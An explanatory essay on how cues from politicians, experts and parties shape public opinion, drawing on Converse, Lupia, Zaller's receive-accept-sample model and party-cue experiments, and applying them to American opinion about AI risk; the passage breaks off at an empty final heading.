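# Elite Cues and Public Opinion on AI

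## What elite cues are, and the question they raise about AI

An elite cue is a signal of where a prominent person or organization stands on an issue, which people use to form their own view without studying the issue. "Elite" here means anyone whose public statements reach many people, such as a politician, a party, an expert, the head of a company, a religious leader, or a well-known commentator. Political scientists, most of them in the United States, have studied these cues for decades because the cues help explain how people who know little about most policies can still hold opinions on them.

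Very few people have worked through a technical argument about whether advanced AI could escape human control, yet most of them answer when a pollster asks. In September 2026, 73% of the Americans who answered Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were concerned about a potential AI threat to human survival. Few of them can have reached that view by studying the question, and political scientists usually suspect that people borrow such views from others. It is much less clear whom they borrow them from. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, still listed which party cues people would get on AI as an open question. A party cue is an elite cue that works through the audience's attachment to a party, or dislike of one.

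### Why a survey answer may have little behind it

The suspicion owes much to a 1964 essay by the political scientist Philip Converse. He drew on a panel study, in which interviewers asked the same sample of American voters the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side from one interview to the next. If they had answered by tossing a coin, 10 in 20 would have done so. Converse inferred from the recorded votes of members of Congress that about 18 in 20 of them would take the same side, but he had no repeated interviews with them.

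Converse argued that few people had changed their minds. If opinions drift, a person's 1960 answer should resemble their 1958 answer more than their 1956 one, because there was less time to drift. But the 1956 answer predicted the 1960 answer just as well. This would happen if a hard core never changed their answers and everyone else answered at random each time. On a question about the roles of government and private business in fields like housing and electric power, this model fitted the data almost perfectly, and fewer than a fifth of voters belonged to the core. It fitted other questions somewhat less well, so some people probably had changed their minds. If everyone outside the core tosses a coin, then 13 in 20 people taking the same side twice implies a core of about three in ten (0.3, plus half of the remaining 0.7, makes 0.65).

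Vague questions could cause the same instability in the answers of people with real views. Converse replied that people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews gave much steadier answers to the same questions. That is a good reply, though the evidence comes from small groups in one country in the 1950s.

Party loyalty was far steadier in these interviews than any policy opinion, which helps explain why party cues matter. Converse distinguished knowing which political ideas go together from knowing why. A voter can learn that her party opposes a programme without learning the reasons, and knowledge of the party's positions spreads much more easily than knowledge of the reasons behind them. He argued that a tiny number of people assemble political ideas into packages, which everyone else receives with most of the reasoning missing. John Zaller later built a full model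 of how leaders' messages shape survey answers.

This doesn't make a figure like the one from the Quinnipiac University Poll noise. People answering at random would have split roughly evenly between concern and unconcern. Something led many respondents to answer the same way, perhaps a cue, their own experience, or the wording of the question.

### Borrowing as a reasonable shortcut

The political scientist Arthur Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, argued that borrowed opinions can serve voters rather well. His evidence came from California's November 1988 ballot, which almost nobody could have mastered. It had 29 propositions, five of them rival plans for insurance reform. Car insurance was expensive and getting more so, the legislature had reached a stalemate, and the campaigns spent over $80 million. The parties gave voters no clear lead, but each plan had a sponsor. The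 Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll* reported that October that trial lawyers backed Proposition 100, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader backed 103, the insurance industry backed 104 and 106, and a state assemblyman and an insurance executive backed 101, and that only Nader's plan was ahead.

Lupia asked voters what they knew about the contents of the five plans and whether they knew which plans the insurance industry favoured. Voters who knew little about the contents but did know the industry's position voted almost exactly like well-informed voters. On Proposition 103 the two groups differed by less than one percentage point. Voters who knew neither the contents nor the industry's position were 49 points away.

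The result is weaker than it looks. *Voters' Use of Endorsements* (2013), a law review article, points out that Lupia surveyed only a small group of voters in Los Angeles. His knowledge score also gave credit for some answers that people had left blank, so a lucky guesser could be counted as well informed. When the same data are rescored without that credit, voters who relied on the cue are 3 to 8 points from the well informed, depending on the proposition, and those without it are 11 to 36 points away. The pattern is less consistent under a stricter standard for "well informed". Still, the cue replaced a good deal of the study that voters would otherwise have needed.

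In remarks carried by Newswise (1998), Lupia and his co-author Mathew McCubbins compared this with taking medication. People make sensible choices on limited information all the time, they said, but need some ability to predict the consequences. A person can also follow the wrong adviser. *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia, 2004), a set of lecture slides based on the pair's book, sets out when a listener has reason to believe a speaker. The speaker tells the listener that one option is better or worse than another, and may be lying. The listener doesn't know whether the speaker shares her interests (probability *c*) or knows anything useful (probability *k*). If nothing else keeps the speaker honest, persuasion requires *c* above one half and *k* above zero. A knowledgeable speaker with opposed interests will lie, so a listener who thinks opposed interests more likely than shared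 ones should ignore the advice. Penalties for lying, or a good chance that somebody will check, can substitute for trust. The listener's beliefs about the speaker also have to be correct, because otherwise the advice persuades her and leaves her worse off.

Lupia and McCubbins tested this in a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly vary the information or wording respondents get, so that they can attribute differences in the answers to it. They told some of 1,464 people that a talk show host, either Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending money on more prisons, and told others nothing about any host. Then they asked how much the host knew about the subject and how often the respondent agreed with him. The host's influence shrank as those two ratings fell. Shared ideology mattered too, but Lupia interpreted this as the result of people expecting agreement and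 knowledge from a host who shared their ideology.

### Who sends cues about AI

These two conditions, shared interests and knowledge, partly explain why some people's views on AI carry more weight than others'. A party leader's supporters assume she shares their interests, but few will consider her an expert on machine learning. Company heads are generally trusted to know their own products, but many people doubt their motives. Independent scientists come closest to meeting both conditions, but scientists disagree with one another, and some work for AI companies or take their money. Religious leaders can appeal to values their followers already share when they talk about work or human dignity. People choose which commentators to follow, often because they already agree with them.

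So the cues conflict, partly because the senders want different things and partly because they are talking about different things. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, said "We need to pump the brakes until we have rules in place", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). By then, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were putting tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). Yet others in the industry were publicly warning about the technology, so someone who wanted to follow the industry's lead on AI would have to choose which part of it to follow.

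Money can also hide where a cue comes from. In 1988 California's insurers paid for groups that looked like consumer organisations, and a voter who didn't know who funded them could follow the industry's advice while meaning to reject it. Voters can make the same mistake when AI companies spend money on candidates and the advertisements mention neither AI nor the donors.

Advocates who want governments to treat AI as a serious danger disagree about strategy, and the right choice depends on whether public opinion follows elites. If it does, advocates should persuade elites first, since voters will follow leaders they trust, and campaigning to the public before then is mostly wasted. If concern arose independently of elites, the public may already be ahead of its leaders, and advocates would do better to show politicians where voters stand. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, quoted in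 ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, described concern as bipartisan and added that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do". His comments partly fit both accounts, because they describe a public that is already worried but still needs leaders to set policy.

### Four ways concern and warnings could rise together

Suppose public concern about AI rises over the same months in which prominent people start to warn about it. The simplest explanation is that the public is following elites. The best evidence for this would be a party leader changing her position and her own party's voters changing theirs to match, while other voters keep their views or move away from hers. If concern grew just as fast among people who never heard the warnings, that would be evidence against this explanation.

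Voters can also influence politicians, who read polls and have elections to win. If this is happening, we would expect the legislators with the most worried constituents to change position before other legislators do, but after their constituents have. A leader who kept an unpopular position until her own voters adopted it would be evidence against this explanation. But timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because a senator who expects voters to turn against AI may speak out before any poll shows the change, and so appear to have caused a shift she only predicted.

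Leaders and the public may also both be reacting to the same events, such as layoffs at a local employer, a new data centre at the edge of town, or a chatbot giving a relative dangerous advice. Shared events look like the better explanation if worry rises soon after such an event and before leaders have commented, including among people who pay no attention to politics. They look like a worse explanation if leaders talked about only one of two similar events and opinion moved only after that one.

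The last possibility is that elites change salience, meaning how much an issue weighs in people's minds and votes, rather than which side they take. People can easily hold a strong view on AI without giving it much weight. Jain (2026), in *NEW POLL*, reported on American voters who thought AI likely to drive humanity extinct but left it off their list of top issues. A leader could have a large effect on such voters by getting them to care more about the issue, without changing their beliefs. If, after months of speeches, more voters named AI as a top issue while the balance between worried and unworried stayed the same, elites would have changed salience alone. If that balance shifted but AI's ranking did not, that would suggest elites had changed people's positions instead.

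These explanations can all be true at once. The same person's worry about jobs could come from experience, while their views on a particular bill come from a party.

### What polls can show

Nearly all of these tests need evidence that opinion changed, but a single poll measures opinion at only one point in time. In September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on a poll taken after warnings from industry figures. That poll alone can't show that the warnings changed opinion, because the figure may have been just as high before them. Only an earlier reading of the same question could show whether it was. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited, so its results show how far the total has moved. A panel study would be needed to show which people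 changed their views and whether they were the ones who had heard a particular leader.

Small changes are also hard to tell from chance. Dreksler and colleagues give the standard calculation for a random sample of 1,000 people, where the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.25/1000), or about 3 percentage points either way. The margin is larger for comparisons between polls or parties. For a change between two such polls, it is about 4.4 points. If each poll includes 330 Democrats and 330 Republicans, the margin on the difference between the parties is about 7.6 points, so a partisan gap of 5 points in one poll could be due to chance.

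And that assumes random samples, which most research on AI opinion lacks. In the database of surveys from 2014 to 2023 that Dreksler and colleagues used, only 18% drew probability samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Another 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments to make the sample resemble the population. Some respondents also give answers that don't reflect real opinions. About 4% typically agree that lizardmen control the world, and when Ipsos asked about a political candidate it had made up, 12% claimed to know at least a fair amount about them.

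Converse's problem also applies to polls on AI. Only 11% of the questions in the database let people answer "I don't know", so respondents may have made up answers to the rest on the spot. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and runs a podcast, that AI is not at the front of most people's minds. Her team therefore avoids technical terms and often offers "Not sure", which a fair number of people choose. Wording also affects the answers of people who do have a view. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn that simple differences in terminology can produce vastly different answers, as can asking about automation within five years rather than within a lifetime. They knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of AI attitudes in the United States. Their evidence comes mainly from the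 United States and Britain, and party cues may work differently in countries with many parties or weak ones.

Survey experiments avoid some of these difficulties because the researcher decides who gets the cue. Suppose one group reads that their party's leader favours strict rules for AI, and another group reads nothing. If the first group then favours strict rules more than the second, the cue caused the difference. But the researcher also ensures that everyone in the first group receives the cue, usually without an opposing argument. Outside the survey, many people would never hear it, and others would hear the opposite view the same day.

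## How messages from leaders become public opinion

A leader's message can change someone's opinion only if that person hears it and then accepts it. John Zaller built his theory of public opinion, the receive-accept-sample (RAS) model, on these two steps and set it out in full in his 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, called it the most influential theory of how public opinion forms, but it mostly failed the test they reported.

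The model uses three terms. Political awareness is how much political information a person takes in and understands, which researchers usually measure with factual questions. A predisposition is a stable value, interest or loyalty that makes a person accept some messages and reject others. A consideration is any reason that might lead someone to decide an issue one way or the other. This last definition comes from *How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion* (Zaller, 1992), the chapter that introduces the model. Zaller admitted there that the model does not describe how people think with full accuracy, because he wanted it to be simple enough to test on ordinary survey data.

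### The four axioms

The reception axiom, one of four listed in the course handout *John Zaller's RAS Model*, is that the more a person engages with an issue, the more likely they are to come across and understand messages about it. If a senator proposes licences for AI developers, someone who follows politics every day will probably hear about it, but someone who avoids the news probably won't unless the proposal gets very wide coverage.

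Under the resistance axiom, people resist arguments that conflict with their predispositions, but only if they know enough to see the conflict. A Republican might reject a bill if she learns that Democratic leaders wrote it. If she never learns who wrote it, her party loyalty gives her no reason to object, and she may accept an argument for it because it sounds sensible.

The arguments people accept stay in memory as considerations, and one person can hold many on both sides of an issue. The accessibility axiom is that the more recently someone has thought about a consideration, the faster they can retrieve it. The response axiom is that people answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at the time. As Zaller explained in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), a man who wants public services but hates taxes may favour cutting services if a pollster asks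 him near the federal income tax deadline. A few months later, after a news report about teacher layoffs, he may take the opposite side.

These last two axioms offer another explanation for the unstable answers that made Converse doubt whether many voters had opinions. In 1990 and again in 1992, the National Election Studies asked 1,352 Americans to place themselves on a seven-point scale, from many fewer government services to many more. Only 22% chose the same point both times. Another 32% moved but stayed on the same side or near the middle, 17% made bigger jumps, and 28% offered no opinion in at least one of the interviews. On Zaller's account, many of the people who jumped had reasons for both answers and responded based on whichever reasons came to mind. Stable answers outnumbered unstable ones by about five to one among the best informed and two to one among the worst informed. That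 fits the resistance axiom, since well-informed people should have rejected more of the arguments from one side. But it doesn't rule out Converse's explanation, because people with no opinion are also likely to be badly informed.

### Why awareness has two opposite effects

The core of the model is a multiplication:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, given that the person received it)

Politically aware people are more likely to receive any message. They are also less likely to accept an unwelcome one, because they are more likely to recognise that it comes from the other side. Whether awareness makes an unwelcome message more or less likely to change someone's opinion depends on which effect is larger.

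The table below uses invented numbers to trace one message among people of low, middle and high awareness, first from the other party's leaders and then from their own party's.

| | Low awareness | Middle awareness | High awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of receiving the message | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance of accepting it from the other party | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| **Chance of change, other party** | **0.16** | **0.25** | **0.135** |
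| Chance of accepting it from their own party | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Chance of change, own party** | **0.18** | **0.45** | **0.81** |

A message from the other party is most likely to change the opinions of people who follow politics moderately closely. They hear it fairly often, and half of those who hear it don't resist it. People have no partisan reason to resist a message from their own party, so the more closely they follow politics, the more likely it is to change their opinion.

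Whether moderately aware people change their opinions most depends on how much coverage the message gets. Suppose the other party's message gets so much coverage that everyone has a 0.9 chance of receiving it. The chances of change then become 0.72 for the least aware, 0.45 for the moderately aware and 0.135 for the most aware, so the least aware are the most likely to change. If the message gets little coverage and the same three groups have chances of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.6 of receiving it, the chances of change become 0.016, 0.05 and 0.09. The most aware are then the most likely to change, though their chance is still small.

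### Agreement and division among leaders

When the leaders of both parties send the same message, Democrats and Republicans who hear it get it from their own side, so the bottom row of the table applies to both. Support for the leaders' view then rises with awareness in both parties, which is the mainstream pattern.

In 1971, Richard Nixon unexpectedly announced wage and price controls, which went against his administration's earlier policy. Commentators across the political spectrum praised the decision. *The mainstream and polarization effects* (Zaller, 1992) describes a survey of political activists that was under way at the time. Support for controls among Republican activists jumped from 37% to 82% almost overnight, while Democratic activists, who already tended to favour controls, hardly changed. Gallup found a rise of only about 10 points in the public as a whole. Activists follow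 politics closely, so they would be expected to move further than the public, but these figures come from different surveys.

If the parties' leaders take opposite sides on an issue nobody had a view on beforehand, each Democrat might receive a message in favour from her own leaders and a message against from the other party's. This example assumes that hearing one message doesn't affect the chance of hearing the other, and that people who accept both split evenly when polled. Among Democrats who have a view, the invented numbers above put 53% of the least aware in favour, compared with 67% of the middle group and 90% of the most aware. Among Republicans, the same percentages are opposed. The partisan gap therefore follows the polarization pattern, growing from about 6 points among the least aware to 34 in the middle group and 81 among the most aware.

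In a 2008 survey of registered voters, Zaller found that well-informed Democrats and Republicans were further apart than poorly informed ones on a wide range of issues, including taxes, abortion, global warming and handguns. The best-informed quarter of voters also combined positions that have no obvious logical connection. In that group, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of those who didn't want higher taxes. The Iraq War was a partial exception, because even poorly informed Democrats and Republicans were far apart on it. Zaller attributed this to the volume of partisan argument about the war.

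A survey taken at one time can't show that leaders caused any of this. Well-informed people with different values might have reasoned their way to different conclusions. Zaller's best evidence against that explanation comes from the Vietnam War.

### How opinion on Vietnam changed

In August 1964 Congress authorised President Lyndon Johnson to use military force in Vietnam, by 88 votes to 2 in the Senate and with no votes against in the House. Public opinion that year showed the mainstream pattern, in which support for the war rose with political awareness among people of differing ideologies, although it seems to have levelled off at about 80% among Republicans. As the war went on and leaders divided, this pattern gave way to polarization, with highly informed liberals and conservatives moving apart.

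Between 1964 and 1966, liberals with a moderate amount of political information became more favourable to the Vietnam War, while those with a great deal of it turned against the war. Zaller calls this a crossover pattern. *Two-sided information flows* (Zaller, 1992) explains how a dominant message and a weaker opposing one can affect parts of the population differently.

The invented numbers show how this could happen. In this example, the pro-war message is loud, and it is unwelcome to liberals because of their values rather than their party, since Johnson was a Democrat. Moderately and highly aware liberals both have a 0.9 chance of hearing it, but the chance of hearing and accepting it is 0.45 for the moderately aware and 0.135 for the highly aware. The early antiwar message is quieter, with a 0.1 chance of reaching the moderately aware and a 0.6 chance of reaching the highly aware. Nine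 in ten liberals who hear it accept it, so the chance of hearing and accepting it is 0.09 for the moderately aware and 0.54 for the highly aware. On balance, moderately aware liberals move towards supporting the war and highly aware liberals move away from it.

Zaller argued that independent reasoning could explain why highly informed liberals and conservatives would gradually drift apart, but it is harder to see why it would lead moderately informed liberals in the opposite direction from better-informed ones. He reported the same pattern in support for Gary Hart and Walter Mondale, rivals in the 1984 Democratic presidential primaries, and in congressional elections.

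However, highly informed liberals would also have heard more bad news from the battlefield, which could have turned them against the war without any influence from leaders. Adam Berinsky compared the two explanations using data from World War II and the Iraq War. According to Good Authority's *Public opinion dynamics during wartime*, he found little evidence that citizens weigh a war's costs and benefits, and concluded that disagreement among political elites is what undermines support. This makes Zaller's account of Vietnam more plausible. But leaders may disagree because a war is going badly, in which case events would still be the underlying cause of the drop in support.

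### Objections to the model

Zaller rarely had a record of which messages a person had heard, so he used general political awareness as a proxy for exposure. But a factory worker who can't name the Speaker of the House may know everything her union has told her about automation. The political scientist Larry Bartels also pointed out that Zaller's statistical models of Vietnam and of congressional elections used variables that weren't quite right. Zaller agreed, and said he should have looked harder for better variables or been clearer that he was using substitutes. But he argued that the crossovers don't depend on the models, because they are visible in the raw data.

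Dobrzynska and Blais tried to observe reception more directly. They used interviews with 3,609 voters during Canada's 1988 election campaign, which was mostly about a proposed free trade agreement with the United States. The governing Conservatives supported the agreement, and the two main opposition parties opposed it. The researchers measured reception by whether voters knew which parties wanted closer ties with the United States. As the reception axiom implies, more of the most aware third knew this (65%) than of the least aware third (30%). But among the voters who knew, awareness did not strengthen the link between predispositions and opinions on free trade. Voters predisposed against the agreement turned against it during the campaign whether or not they were highly aware.

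This counts against the resistance axiom, though perhaps less than it seems to. In the model, awareness helps people resist because it tells them who holds which position, and this part of the test included only voters who already knew the parties' positions. Dobrzynska and Blais prefer the interpretation that in a fierce campaign, anyone who receives the messages can connect them to their own values. A defender of the model could say that it allows for this, since awareness should matter less when messages are loud and familiar. Dobrzynska and Blais anticipated this defence and objected that if researchers can decide after the fact how loud or familiar a message was, they can make the model fit almost any result.

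In autumn 2002, some highly informed Republicans opposed invading Iraq, although a Republican president and nearly every Republican in Congress supported it. The political scientists Stanley Feldman, Leonie Huddy and George Marcus considered this damaging to Zaller's model. Zaller could easily accommodate it by adding age, gender and attitudes to immigrants to the model's list of predispositions. But he admitted that with data from a single survey, the model can be made to fit such cases without really explaining them. Its predictions are easier to prove wrong when messages change over time or reach some people and not others.

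Paul Goren questioned whether awareness matters as much as Zaller believed. Survey answers contain random error, and after correcting for it, Goren found that poorly informed people linked their values to their policy opinions as closely as well-informed people did. Zaller replied that the correction also removes the wavering of people with mixed considerations, a large part of what he was trying to explain. When he reran two of Goren's tests with the same correction for everyone, the link between values and opinions was about 60% stronger in the best-informed third than in the worst-informed third. But he accepted that he shouldn't have used people's ideological labels to measure the values of the poorly informed, as he had in one of his main analyses of the mainstream and polarization patterns.

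Other critics think the model makes citizens too passive. Cindy Kam pointed to psychological evidence that people engaged in a subject can argue back against messages they dislike. Zaller replied that people can do this but seldom do in politics, and he cited opinion on the federal deficit. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit an important problem in 2007, when George W. Bush was president, but less likely in 2011, under Barack Obama. The reversal was largest among the best informed, who should have been the most able to think for themselves.

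Abortion fits Kam's view better. When the parties took opposing positions on it, highly informed partisans who didn't care much about the issue tended to adopt their party's view. Some of those who did care changed parties instead. Over fifteen years, people's opinions on abortion (a correlation of 0.59) were almost as stable as their party loyalties (0.63). So the model seems to work best on issues that people don't feel strongly about.

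### What Zaller changed in 2012

Zaller wrote less in his 1992 book about why leaders hold their positions. He described an imaginary country called Purple Land, where scientifically minded experts develop policies, debate them openly and pass them through politicians to the public. By 2012 he thought this was wrong. On abortion, feminists and religious conservatives fought their way into parties that did not at first share their priorities, and scientific evidence had little to do with it. He now believes new party positions come mainly from interest groups and activists, who work to get candidates committed to their cause nominated. He still thinks influence runs mostly from the top down, but he no longer thinks experts are at the top.

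He also came to think that politicians often follow the public, including opinions that polls don't show. He used V. O. Key's term "latent opinion" for the view that voters will hold later, often at the next election, once a policy has had its effects and opponents have attacked it. In 1988 only 18% of Americans were willing to send troops to defend Saudi Arabia if Iran attacked. Less than two years later Iraq invaded neighbouring Kuwait, and more than 75% favoured sending troops. People had answered honestly in 1988 but couldn't predict what they would think in a crisis.

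Zaller applied this to Vietnam, his own best case. In 1963, John F. Kennedy told a friendly journalist that the United States had no chance of staying in Vietnam, but that he couldn't give the territory up to the communists and then get re-elected. Lyndon Johnson had similar fears. So the leaders whose messages produced the mainstream pattern in 1964 apparently chose those messages because they expected voters to punish them for giving up Vietnam.

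Something similar happened before the Iraq War. In a Gallup poll of September 2002, 79% of Americans favoured an invasion if other countries took part, but only 38% if the United States had to act alone. Democrats who voted against giving the president authority to act alone would have been in line with the polls. Yet a party strategist told the *Washington Post* that every House Democrat in a difficult race planned to vote for that authority, and more than a dozen Democrats said many colleagues who opposed the president's strategy would also vote for it because they feared a backlash.

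If politicians mostly send the messages they expect to work, studies of real events will overstate leaders' influence, because researchers never observe the speeches that politicians decided not to give. The RAS model could still correctly describe how the speeches they did give spread through the public, but that would not show that a leader could have persuaded voters of the opposite.

Zaller also questioned how much some of these adopted opinions matter. He cited Gabriel Lenz's finding that voters who take up their party's position during a campaign don't base their vote on it. They may repeat the party line in a survey as a condition of belonging to a coalition that promises them something they care about more.

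### What the model predicts for AI

The predictions below are about how opinion changes after party leaders speak, in a country with two main parties. A scientist's warning, by contrast, may carry no party label, and until party leaders take a side on it, party loyalty gives people little reason to accept or reject it.

If the leaders of both parties agree, for example, that AI companies need strict rules, support for strict rules should rise among both Democrats and Republicans, and the partisan gap should stay small. Support should rise most among people who follow politics closely and hardly change among those who follow it least, unless the coverage becomes very heavy. If people who ignore politics became worried about AI as early and as strongly as people who follow it closely, while leaders were saying little, the model would not explain their worry.

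If leaders split by party, the partisan gap should appear first, and be widest, among the most politically aware people. Poorly informed Democrats and Republicans should keep giving similar answers for some time, and diverge only if the debate becomes prominent enough. If one party's message is much more prominent, moderately aware supporters of the other party may at first move towards the opposing side, as moderately informed liberals did on Vietnam.

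The third possibility is that one party's leaders disagree while the other party is united. Suppose that some Republican leaders want strict rules for AI and others want almost none, while Democratic leaders all want strict rules. Aware Democrats should then move towards strict rules. Republicans would receive opposing messages from their own leaders and couldn't use party loyalty alone to decide which to reject. If they accept each message as readily as any other from their own side, the invented numbers give a 3% chance that a Republican of low awareness accepts both, a 20% chance in the middle group and a 66% chance among the most aware. The Republicans who follow politics most closely would be the most ambivalent, and their answers should depend heavily on the wording of the question and on recent news, unless some other predisposition settles the matter for them, such as religious belief,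 distrust of big companies or loyalty to one leader. Aware Republicans would then divide along those lines, and the partisan gap on AI should be smaller than if the two parties had taken opposite sides.

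## How far voters follow their party

If voters take their views from party leaders, changing only the party label on a policy should change who supports it. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, tested this on American students with an invented newspaper report about welfare. Some read about a generous plan that paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child and included full medical insurance, college tuition and a guaranteed job when benefits ended. Others read about a harsh plan that paid $250 a month for at most 18 months, with no job training, housing or food stamps. No real American programme was more generous than the first plan or harsher than the second. Cohen told the students either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse, and included a quotation from each side.

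He had picked 79 students with strong party loyalties and firm views on welfare. On a seven-point scale, the liberals' average support was 5.5 when Democrats backed the plan and 3.2 when Democrats opposed it. The conservatives averaged 5.5 when Republicans backed it and 2.7 when Republicans opposed it. Whether the plan was generous or harsh had no direct effect on either group's support.

The students did respond to the plans' contents when they weren't told the parties' positions. In two further experiments, Cohen gave some students no party positions and told others that Republicans backed the generous plan and Democrats the harsh one, the opposite of what they would have expected. The table shows average support among 54 liberals, who each read about one plan, and 28 conservatives, who compared both.

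| | Generous plan | Harsh plan |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, no party positions | 4.75 | 3.31 |
| Liberals, unexpected party positions | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Conservatives, no party positions | 3.00 | 4.71 |
| Conservatives, unexpected party positions | 5.00 | 3.57 |

These effects are very large, but the design favoured large effects. The students were unusually partisan, and the parties in the report were almost unanimous. Most students who got party positions learned both parties' positions at once, so it is hard to tell whether liberals moved towards the Democrats or away from the Republicans. In a smaller follow-up with 29 liberals, Cohen dropped the quotations and told some participants only that Democrats opposed the generous plan. Average support was 4.1 in that group and 5.2 among those who got no party position.

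In the original experiment, the students rated the details of the plan 5.7 out of 7 as an influence on their view, and the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican only 3.3. But they expected party positions to influence other people, especially their political opponents. So asking people why they hold a view, on AI or anything else, is a poor way to find out whether they got it from a party.

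### Real politicians and their voters

Donald Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements about policy, so Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, could use his actual statements in a survey experiment. The people most likely to adopt his position, whether it was liberal or conservative, were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics, and self-described conservatives. A self-described conservative who moves to the left because Trump did can't be relying mainly on conservative principles. However, Trump has an unusually devoted personal following, and a less prominent Republican might have had less influence.

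People who take surveys also know that someone is studying them. To avoid this problem, Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, worked with eight Democratic state legislators in the Midwest, who sent their constituents official letters with randomly varied contents. One legislator first wrote to about half of 1,146 voters, stating his position on issues where they did not already share it. A week later, interviewers reached 395 of the 1,146 for a telephone survey that seemed unrelated to the letters. Voters who had been sent a letter were 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with him on an issue it covered. The margin of error is about 6 points either way, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice as large.

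The other seven legislators wrote about 17 issues, including the minimum wage and driving licences for undocumented immigrants. Some constituents got a letter with no policy in it, some a position with a sentence or two of justification, and some the same position with several paragraphs of argument. Broockman and Butler scored opinions as 0 for disagreement with the legislator, 0.5 for no opinion and 1 for agreement. The brief letters raised the average score by 0.039 and the long ones by 0.022. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra arguments helped. Constituents also did not think less of a legislator who took a position they had opposed. The researchers could rule out a fall in approval of more than about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

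This shows that some voters follow an elected official, which is not quite the same as following a party. The legislators preferred not to mention their party in the letters, so the researchers didn't ask voters which party they supported. They used approval of Barack Obama as a rough substitute and found no clear difference between his supporters and his critics. Most constituents probably knew little about their legislator before the letter came. They may have deferred to the office, or assumed that someone who works on these issues full-time knows more than they do.

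Panel studies can show whether voters also follow candidates during real campaigns. A voter who agrees with her candidate may have chosen him for his policies or adopted the policies after choosing him. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz worked out which came first by comparing people's answers before and after an issue became prominent. In the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. People who learned during the campaign where Bush and Al Gore stood often changed their view to match the candidate they already preferred, but Lenz found little evidence that people changed candidate to match their view. He found much the same in other campaigns in the United States and Europe, although voters did reward and punish politicians for the state of the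 economy.

However, candidates give reasons as well as positions. Broockman and Butler point out that panel data can't show whether voters deferred to a candidate or found the arguments convincing. Their experiments with letters distinguish the two better, though only for little-known politicians.

Denmark provides a rare case in which parties changed position too quickly for their voters to change party. In *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021), Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard studied two sudden reversals on major welfare benefits, using five rounds of interviews with the same people around the time of the reversals. Supporters of the parties that switched changed their own opinions immediately and substantially, even when the new position contradicted what they had believed before. This is probably the best evidence that voters follow their party strongly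 outside artificial experiments and outside American politics. The benefits were well known and many Danes relied on them, so voters were not just adopting a position on something they had no opinion about.

### How much the policy itself matters

Cohen's students gave the contents of a policy almost no weight once they knew the parties' positions. John Bullock got a different result in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011). In two experiments, people read newspaper-style articles about proposed changes to health care for the poor. Bullock varied what the changes would do and which party's legislators supported them. When people had a reasonable description of the policy, its contents affected their opinions at least as much as the party cues did. The cues also didn't seem to make people think less about the policy.

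Part of the disagreement may arise because Cohen deliberately recruited students with strong loyalties. Bullock acknowledged that his result is limited because people outside experiments rarely have even a modest amount of information about a policy.

More recent work is consistent with Bullock's. According to NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that clear information about a policy made people less likely to let party cues dictate their opinions. Encouraging them to think harder about politics had no measurable effect. If both results hold up, people follow their party more because they lack information than because they don't think hard enough.

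In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand found that messages were about as persuasive to people who knew that their party's leader disagreed as to everyone else. They showed 4,531 Americans persuasive messages, 48 in all, on 24 policy issues. Some people also learned that their own party's leader, either Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side. The leader's position did change people's views, often by more than the message did.

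As an example with invented numbers, suppose an argument raises voters' support for a policy by 4 points, and learning that their party's leader opposes it lowers their support by 6. Voters who hear both end up about 2 points less supportive than voters who hear neither. Someone who measured only their final opinions might conclude that they had ignored the argument, even though it offset most of the leader's influence.

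Arguments may influence voters less when the parties are far apart. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus ran experiments on offshore oil drilling and on a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who came to the United States as children. They varied the strength of the arguments on each side and whether they described the parties as polarized. When they did not, people tended to side with the stronger argument, even if their party had endorsed the other side. When they did, people followed their party even if it had the weaker argument, and were more confident in their opinions.

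This is hard to reconcile with the finding about Trump and Biden. Tappin and his colleagues covered many more issues, so their study is probably the better guide to what happens when a leader contradicts an argument on a typical issue. But they studied a country that was already polarized, and they didn't vary how divided people thought the parties were. Arguments about a new issue may still have more influence before the parties take sides on it.

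### Information or loyalty

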